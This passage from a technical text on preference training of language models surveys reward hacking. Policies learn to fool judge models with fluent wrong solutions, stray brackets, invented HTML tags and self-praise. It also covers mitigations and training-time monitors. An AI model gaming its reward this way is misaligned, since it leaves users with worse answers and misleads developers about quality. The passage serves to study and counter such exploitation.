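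Shen and colleagues also argue that the subtraction makes training more robust to an unreliable reward model. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, and that the model accepts wrong replies at a rate $c_0$ and rejects right ones at a rate $c_1$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ earns $c_0+(1-c_0-c_1)p$ on average. If the starting policy is right with probability $p_0$, the difference between their average rewards is $(1-c_0-c_1)(p-p_0)$. The subtraction removes the constant term $c_0$, so false acceptances no longer inflate the reward. Prompts on which the model often errs also count for less, because $1-c_0-c_1$ is smaller for them, but that factor was there before the subtraction. The calculation also assumes that the model accepts all wrong replies equally often. If it doesn't, a policy that learned to write D in place of C would raise $c_0$.

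Shen and colleagues also multiply the new reward by the ratio of the original reward's running mean to the new one's, so that both have the same scale. In the example, once the average score had risen from 0.612 to 0.70, this ratio would be about 8. Multiplying the reward by 8 has the same effect as dividing α by 8, so some of the improvement in the experiments may come from stronger optimization.

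The improvement over plain PPO was clear in some tests and tiny in others. GPT-4 compared replies from the two policies, both based on Llama 7B, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The version with five stored replies won 32.4% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 14.7%. Storing five replies instead of one raised the lead from about 3 points to about 18 on helpfulness, and from about 3 to about 28 on summaries.

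Two other reward models gave different estimates of the benefit. On the same dialogue data, UltraRM ranked the new policy above plain PPO in 54.4% of cases and PairRM did so in 77.2%, although both reward models were trained on the same preference dataset. With a Mistral model, the MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.90, but the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

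### Direct methods overoptimize too

A policy overoptimizes when it keeps improving on the training objective while its real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for policies trained against a reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it doesn't. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven temperatures and three losses. The losses were DPO; SLiC, which stops widening the gap between the two implicit rewards once it reaches 1; and IPO, which pulls the gap towards a fixed value and penalizes overshooting. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

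For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its start. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The fitting error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the results support a rise followed by a fall more than they support this particular formula.

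When the temperature was low, policies typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with more training. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, and the larger models were less affected. IPO deteriorated least, with little or no decline in the largest model. This fits the problem with hard labels, because IPO, like InfoNCA, has a finite best gap.

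The policies, especially the smaller ones, exploited length among other features. But correcting for length only shifted the decline and may have made it worse.

In reinforcement learning, a policy can find new replies that the reward model overrates. In a direct method, the policy is its own implicit reward model, so an error about replies outside the data directly affects which replies it produces. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small decision tree and a single preference between two paths. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths that weren't in the data. Leaving D out of the data therefore prevents the judge's rating of D from affecting the policy, but training can still make the policy more likely to produce D.

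The training statistics gave little indication of when the win rate had peaked. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship that disappeared when the researchers compared models of the same size. A developer who wants to stop at the peak therefore has to sample replies from several checkpoints and evaluate them, which offsets some of the computation saved by the offline method.

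### Fresh samples or a different loss

When reinforcement learning beats DPO, the cause could be its loss or its constant supply of new replies. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) separated the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by running DPO on new replies as well. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The starting policy wrote all the replies in the offline version, while the current policy wrote new ones at every step in the online version. They also tested intermediate versions, in which they replaced the policy that wrote the replies with the current one only every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

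A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the replies to general instructions. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring of these replies. GPT-4o judged the replies on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which measure general instruction following.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
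| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

DPO closes most of the gap when it trains on new replies. On MATH500, it reached 58.9% with a refresh only every 100 updates. Online DPO and GRPO are too close to rank. Their order reversed when an older GPT-4 judged Arena-Hard, with 60.1% for online DPO and 55.0% for GRPO. The offline pairs came from the same model that the researchers then trained, but they became outdated as the policy changed.

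Online DPO also avoided a problem described in the previous section, because the log-probabilities of the preferred replies didn't fall much. Adding an imitation term didn't help.

Sampling new replies during training doesn't correct a faulty reward. The reward model favoured long answers, and replies grew longer during online and semi-online training. Online DPO on general instructions also lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math and general instructions together gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

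*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a controlled comparison, also suggests that freshness can matter, but only in some conditions. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the same software and data for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, imitation of correct solutions 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. Li reports no reinforcement-learning results for the two larger sizes. On the harder MATH problems, five of the methods at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of each other, and GRPO came fourth.

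Part of the GSM8K gap may reflect how models format their answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict formatting rules and 62.9% under flexible ones.

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters and found none significantly better. But with five runs each and a strict correction for multiple tests, the study could easily miss a useful gain. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and even that difference wasn't significant. SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO. It scored 11.5 points lower at 1.5 billion parameters but was the best method at 7 billion, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

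Fresh samples also have an advantage in image generation. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures, by 2.9 to 19.3 points. Plain imitation worked better offline, because the images in the fixed dataset were better than those the model generated quickly during training. Imitation benefits from new samples only if they are good, while a contrastive loss can also learn from bad ones.

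Contrastive losses occasionally do better than reinforcement learning. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a planner with each method, and an agent that followed its plans succeeded 21% of the time with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The researchers think choosing between plans suits a pairwise loss. The difference is small, and the number of instructions the agent never solved fell only from 175 to 166.

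### Cost and stability

Unlike offline DPO, online DPO has to generate replies during training. Its training step still needs only two replies per prompt, while GRPO holds a whole group in memory. Refreshing the generating model only every 10 or 100 updates lets a developer generate many replies in parallel, which Lanchantin and colleagues expect to save more time as models get larger.

Offline training saves the most time when a single attempt is slow, which is why *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with offline DPO. A language model scores several runs on each task, and each of the two best runs is paired with each of the two worst, giving four pairs. This produced about 21,000 pairs, and DPO required no further interaction with the environment. All the scoring is done in advance, so the developer can inspect the scores before the policy learns from them.

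Neither approach is reliably more stable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as often steadier than PPO but more prone to length bias and to overfitting noisy labels. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO frequently diverged without warning. They reduced this by raising the Adam optimizer's epsilon, a constant that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny. In the mathematics runs with new replies, both DPO and GRPO made the policy's word choices much less varied, and the researchers didn't find a dependable remedy.

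Reinforcement learning can make a model worse, too. In Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with CISPO, another variant of GRPO, scored 5.2%, compared with 31.2% for the untrained model.

Reinforcement learning is most stable when the reward penalizes the fault. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model whose output must follow a strict format. With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO broke the format, because its loss compared only the two recorded replies and left all others unsupervised. GRPO kept to the format every time, even with no KL penalty, because any invalid output immediately received a reward of −1.

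## How a policy learns to exploit its reward

Reinforcement learning removes the faults that a reward penalizes, but the same process makes rewarded faults, such as the self-praise in reply D, more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward while the quality that the reward is meant to measure stagnates or falls.

### Quality, bias and noise

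A judge's score for a reply has three parts:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(x,y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the reply's true quality. The bias $b$ is an error that recurs whenever the judge sees that reply, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that changes from one judgement to the next and averages to zero. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits a judge's score in the same way.

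Noise slows training but doesn't steer it. The judge overrates a reply one time and underrates it the next, so over many samples the noise cancels out of the policy gradient. Bias pushes in the same direction every time. (A fitted reward model always gives the same reply the same score, so chance errors in its training labels turn into bias.)

The judge in the running example has no noise. Its biases are −0.2 for A, 0 for B, +0.4 for C and +1.0 for D. To see where optimization leads, write $\kappa=1/\alpha$ for its strength. Under the exponential formula, a small increase in $\kappa$ changes each reply's log-probability in proportion to how far its score lies above the current average. The averages of quality and bias therefore change at these rates:

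$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\kappa}=\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Cov}(q,b),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[b]}{d\kappa}=\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Cov}(q,b)$$

The variances and the covariance are computed over the replies that the policy gives at that strength. The covariance is the same in both formulas, so the part with the larger variance gains more. At the start, quality has the larger variance, 0.152 against 0.072 for bias. But training removes the poor replies that the judge recognizes, which leaves less variation in quality. Eventually the policy gives almost only A and D. D's bias is 1.2 higher than A's and its quality is 1.0 lower, so stronger optimization now favours D.

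| Temperature α | A | B | C | D | Mean score | Mean true quality | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 40% | 28% | 2% | 0.612 | 0.540 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 27% | 7% | 10% | 0.737 | 0.720 | 0.30 |
| 0.16 | 59% | 23% | 5% | 14% | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 11% | 1% | 29% | 0.833 | 0.656 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 21% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 78% | 0.955 | 0.218 | 2.76 |

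The score rises in every row. True quality peaks at an α of about 0.16 and then falls well below its starting level. The average bias, the gap between the two columns, first shrinks from 0.072 to 0.018 because training removes C, which was also overrated. So at α = 0.2 the judge looks more accurate on average than before training, although D is already five times as common.

If bias were independent of quality, the covariance would be zero and quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues work out the case where the two are independent and normally distributed. Quality then accounts for a fraction $\operatorname{Var}(q)/(\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(b))$ of every gain in score, which is half if the variances are equal. Quality can fall only if the bias is high where quality is low, as it is with D.

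### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

By 2022, researchers had often seen quality fall as the reward rose, but collecting enough human labels to measure this carefully was too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO and scored its replies with both the proxy and the gold model.

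The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell along the curve $d\,(a-b\log d)$, which Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to direct methods. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so the gold score peaked later. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study gives no explicit law for the amount of data. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one and peaked at almost the same distance, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

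The gold score did fall, so independent errors can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to give them higher scores, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Gao and colleagues used a language model as the gold model, as they did for the proxies, so its errors may resemble the proxies' errors more than a person's would. The study also leaves out the mistakes people make when they label. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating the curves to policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

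### More convincing answers to school mathematics

A judge can also fail without the initial period of improvement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judges were ordinary language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each was given a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the judge's scores for "Yes" and "No". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Wang tested twelve policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each.

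In the eleven pairs where Wang logged acceptance, the judge accepted a growing share of the policy's answers to held-out problems. Accuracy on those problems, averaged over each pair's runs, never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value, and in several pairs it collapsed. The table covers the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
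|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

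AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The fooled fraction measures how far the false-positive rate has moved from its starting value towards 100%, averaged over steps 101 to 150. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and an average of 60% over those steps, the fraction is 0.5.

The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with one mistake. In one, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82.

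To test whether the judges' rewards had prevented improvement, Wang repeated the training with a reward for matching the true answer. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its failure to improve under the judge's reward was due to the judge. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. The run may have been too short for it to learn much from any reward, though a judge's reward could still make it much worse.

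These accuracies are for the policy's most likely answer. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose at first. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen 23 points for sampled answers but only 3.5 points for its most likely answer, too little to distinguish from chance. Training had mainly made the policy give its most likely answer more often. This benefits someone who receives sampled answers, but it isn't an improvement in arithmetic ability. The same thing happened with the true-answer reward.

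### Why better judges held out longer, and what twelve pairs can't settle

Across the twelve pairs, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69. A likely reason is that GRPO compares the answers in a group. A judge with a low AUC often gives a wrong answer the highest score in its group, so the policy learns from the first steps to write wrong answers of that kind. This happens less often with a high-AUC judge, so the policy has to get more sums right to score highly. In the terms used above, a better judge's score varies more with quality and less with bias.

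A judge's AUC is only a rough guide to how easily the policy can fool it. The Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters and the Llama judge with 8 billion have almost the same AUC, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more. Size is no better a guide across model families. The larger judge in each family was harder to fool, but among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

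A rival explanation is that the time a policy takes to fool its judge depends on the gap in capability between them. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this, and both results contradicted it. In one, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion judge has a larger gap than the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion judge. It should therefore take at least as long to fool its judge, but it did so 3.5 times sooner. Over all twelve pairs, however, the data can't formally separate the two explanations. The 95% interval for the AUC correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

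Only one pair had a judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges of strong policies. Wang also used no judges that were trained to judge or that reasoned before answering.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters on the same problems. The reward was the log-probability that the policy itself gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy climbed from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with the true answers. When training continued far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with stock phrases to the effect that no other answer was logically possible, or repeated the final answer many times.

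The difference may come from the policies. A reward for correct answers also raised the Qwen3 model above 90% almost at once, which suggests that the model could already solve most of the problems and that training mostly reinforced this ability. Wang's policies had much less to gain, so exploiting the judge was the easiest way to raise their score from the start.

### Planting a known bias in a rubric judge

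With an ordinary judge, nobody knows which of its many biases the policy has found, or when. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment that adds a single known bias to a rubric judge's score:

$$r_{\text{biased}}=r_{\text{clean}}+w\,b_{\text{target}}$$

The clean score comes from a judge that applies the rubric. A second judge checks for one feature and sets $b_{\text{target}}$ to 1 if the reply has it and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the sum of the two parts, which the researchers record separately. The clean judge has its own biases, so its score is a reference point rather than the true quality.

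The experiments used four features: particular words, a kindly tone with blessings, a fixed reply structure, and self-praise. Testing each one on two datasets, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (health questions), gave eight settings. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, and both judges were a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters.

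The policy exploited the bias in six settings, but it did not pick up the kindly tone on VerInstruct or the fixed structure on HealthBench. The researchers define the onset of exploitation as the step where the biased score has diverged from the clean one and the feature is common among the highest-scoring replies. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

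| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score | Same training, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Kindly tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
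| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The first three rows show scores on HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 42.8. The others show scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, where it scored 31.7. By exploiting a bias, the policy therefore lost some or all of the improvement that training would have given it, and in four of the six settings it ended up worse than the untrained model.

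Most of these policies scored about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares replies. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge favors the same features as the biased judge.

### What makes a bias quick to find and easy to amplify

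The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a successful reply has the biased feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful reply. When the ratio is 1, the feature is equally common in both. When it is near 0.5, as for self-praise, successful replies have the feature less often than unsuccessful ones. The clean part of the score then favors replies without it, so the policy takes much longer to find the feature.

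In both datasets, a lower ratio went with a later onset. The chance of getting the right order in both by luck is 1 in 36, which is only suggestive with six runs. The order isn't perfect when all six runs are ranked together, because particular words on VerInstruct have the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The relation held when the researchers changed the weight $w$ to 0.3 or 1.0, although a larger weight sped up learning.

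The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is at the start, which should also matter because a policy can only reinforce replies it samples. Wang and colleagues say rarity is probably why the policy didn't exploit two of the biases. It might have exploited them with more training.

Once the policy had found a bias, the rewarded feature usually became much more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps at every weight to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring replies. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly. It produced the particular words every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the structure in only 66%. A feature that the model can't reliably produce on request spreads slowly, even when the reward for it is large.

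*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking of LLM judges, asks whether one can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. Self-praise was slow to appear and did the most damage on both datasets. It corresponds to reply D, which is rare at first and has the largest bias.

### The KL penalty as a brake

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit this exploitation. In the running example, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 raises quality from 0.22 to 0.72. But the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, so it limits A's gains as well as D's. A developer who doesn't know the true quality also can't tell from the scores that α = 0.16 is the best setting.

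In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point helped no more than stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, which made the proxy more misleading. They add that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Rare but enormous errors in the reward can make the KL penalty ineffective. A policy can put a tiny probability on replies with these errors, which adds little KL divergence, and still get a very high average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed.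 A judge's probability of "yes" can't exceed 1, so it avoids this particular failure, but its log-odds have no upper limit. Quality can also collapse when errors are light-tailed, as it does in the running example, where no error is larger than 1.0.

### Gradient regularization

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward without limiting how far it can move. A wrong answer that earns full marks only with a certain odd arrangement of brackets is on such a peak, because a small change to it loses the reward. A correct answer should keep its reward when its wording changes slightly.

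Near a sharp peak, small changes to the policy's parameters make a large difference to the expected reward $J$, so its gradient $g=\nabla J$ tends to be large. The method subtracts a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2$ from the objective. Differentiating this exactly would require second derivatives. Instead, the method computes the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a small step $\delta$ further along the gradient:

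$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,g(\theta)-\eta\gamma\,\frac{g(\theta+\delta g(\theta))-g(\theta)}{\delta}$$

Both gradients use the same sampled replies, so computing the second adds little time. In one experiment the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

The main test with a judge again used GSM8K. The judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had access to the true answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' accuracy on test problems.

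| Policy | Untrained | No brake | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Even a judge that had the correct answer was easy to fool. Without regularization, the policies learned to write extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger one lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularization worked best for both policies, although the figures for the larger one seem to come from a single run. The judge was still less effective than a rule-based reward that checked the answer exactly, with which the two policies reached 56.2% and 75.7% under the same regularization.

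The gradient norm also rose as the hacking began in the run without a brake. This fits the idea of sharp peaks.

Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the KL reference worked better than any weaker penalty they tried, although the earlier result showed that $k$ resets are equivalent in theory to a single run at α/$k$. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy with 1 billion parameters won 78.1% of comparisons with the reference summaries with resets, and 62.2% with a fixed reference. They attribute this to the end of each round, when the reward levels off and the gradient norm shrinks, leaving the policy in a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. The theory applies only to training that reaches the optimum, and real training stops before that.

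The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, a smooth true reward and a way to measure how close two actions are. Text has none of these in an obvious form, and changing one digit in a mathematical answer can make it wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour an error that covers a broad, flat region, which would make the gradient norm misleading, though they have not seen this happen. The bonus for self-praise in CHERRL looks like such an error, since any self-praising sentence earns it, but no experiment here tests the method on a bias of this kind.

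### Several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of an ensemble:

$$\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \frac1k\sum_i r_i-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

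Suppose three models all give A a score of 0.8, and give D scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. D's mean is 0.833, so D still beats A under the mean, but its minimum is 0.5, well below A's. With $\lambda=0.5$, the variance penalty lowers D only to 0.806, still just ahead of A, so $\lambda$ has to suit the scale of the scores. If all three models give D 1.0, none of these rules ranks D below A.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of the 2022 study, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. Their ensembles had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With PPO and no KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented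 it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects that ensembles need more memory and computing. A more basic limit is that members of an ensemble share errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives this as one reason why ensembles reduce reward hacking without ending it, and finds that the trained policy retains a doubt that every judge in a jury shares.

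Rentschler and Roberts saw the same limit when they averaged the log-probabilities of four judges from different model families. Training was smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the end, as it had with one judge. Averaging log-probabilities gives extra weight to a dissenter. If three judges put 99% on "Yes" and the fourth puts 1%, the result corresponds to 31%, while a plain average would give 74.5%. So the policy must have found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

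Giving the judge a little outside information did help. When it saw the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long run, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. This takes much less work than labelling every problem, although the test covered only one set of problems with short numerical answers.

### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning of reward exploitation is a score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. That measure needs to use correct answers or human checks on new problems, because a second language model may favor the same answers as the judge, as the Arena-Hard results for CHERRL suggest.

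Accuracy on the training samples is a poor warning sign of reward exploitation. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the policy was already fooling the judge substantially before this accuracy peaked, so a developer who waits for it to drop reacts too late. Comparing sampled answers with the policy's most likely answer shows how much of an early gain comes from the policy concentrating on answers it already preferred.

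Reading the highest-scoring replies also helps. In the running example, D is rare in a random sample, but every reply scored above 0.9 is D. The best comparison is between replies to similar prompts early and late in training, because a closing sentence of self-praise looks harmless until it appears in half the replies.

Wang and colleagues automated this comparison with an agent that could search the training logs but had no access to the clean score or the planted bias. Its estimates of when the exploit began were off by 20 steps on average across six runs. Monitors that read a few samples from each checkpoint, without comparing checkpoints, missed the exploit in three of the six, and giving them the scores didn't help. All six runs contained an exploit, so they can't be used to measure the rate of false alarms.

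A rising gradient norm is an extra sign that the policy is exploiting its reward. Measuring it takes little compute and no labels, but a broad, flat error in the reward may not make the norm rise.

All of these checks need to continue even if early training looks clean. In CHERRL's two self-praise settings, exploitation began at steps 460 and 478, so a 300-step pilot run would not have shown it.

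## Calibrating the reward so that its scores keep their meaning

Several of these checks compare a judge's scores with the policy's accuracy, which makes sense only if a score has a meaning of its own. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the replies it scores 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those it scores 0.6, and so on.

### Ten replies and four judges

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts replies into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct replies in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of replies:

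$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}_m-\text{average score}_m\,\big|$$

Suppose a judge scores ten replies. It gives 0.9 to five, three of which are correct, and 0.3 to the other five, one of which is correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. For these ten replies it is 0.25. If a reply is correct with probability $p$ and the judge scores it $q$, the expected squared difference is

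$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $q=p$, so a judge gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Unlike these two measures, AUC, the ranking measure from the previous section, depends only on the order of the scores (a tie counts as half). The table compares the judge above with three others on the same ten replies, with each distinct score as its own bin.

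| Judge | Scores | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 for five, 0.3 for five | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Corrected | 0.6 and 0.2 for the same replies | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.4 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Compressed | 0.6 for the four correct, 0.5 for the six wrong | 0.46 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The constant judge has no calibration error because it gives every reply the same score, and that score matches the share of correct replies, four in ten. A policy learns nothing from identical scores. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, never choose between two judges on calibration error alone. The compressed judge has the largest calibration error, but it would be the best of the four for GRPO because it always ranks correct replies above incorrect ones.

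The calibration error also depends on the bins, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. If a single bin covers both 0.5 and 0.6, the compressed judge's error drops from 0.46 to 0.14.

### Which distortions reach the policy

Suppose a judge scores each reply to a prompt as $c\,r+d$, where $r$ is the right score for that reply and the constants $c>0$ and $d$ are the same for every reply to the prompt. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes $d$, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes $c$. Variants that only subtract the mean keep $c$, so a prompt with a large $c$ influences the policy more than one with a small $c$.

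The next table shows this for replies A, B and C from the running example, with true quality as the right score.

| Scores for A, B and C | Advantages, mean subtracted | Advantages, also divided |
|---|---|---|
| True quality: 1.0, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.47, 0.07, −0.53 | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 |
| Shifted by 0.2: 1.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.47, 0.07, −0.53 | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 |
| Halved: 0.5, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.23, 0.03, −0.27 | 1.14, 0.16, −1.30 |
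| The judge's scores: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.20, 0.00, −0.20 | 1.22, 0.00, −1.22 |

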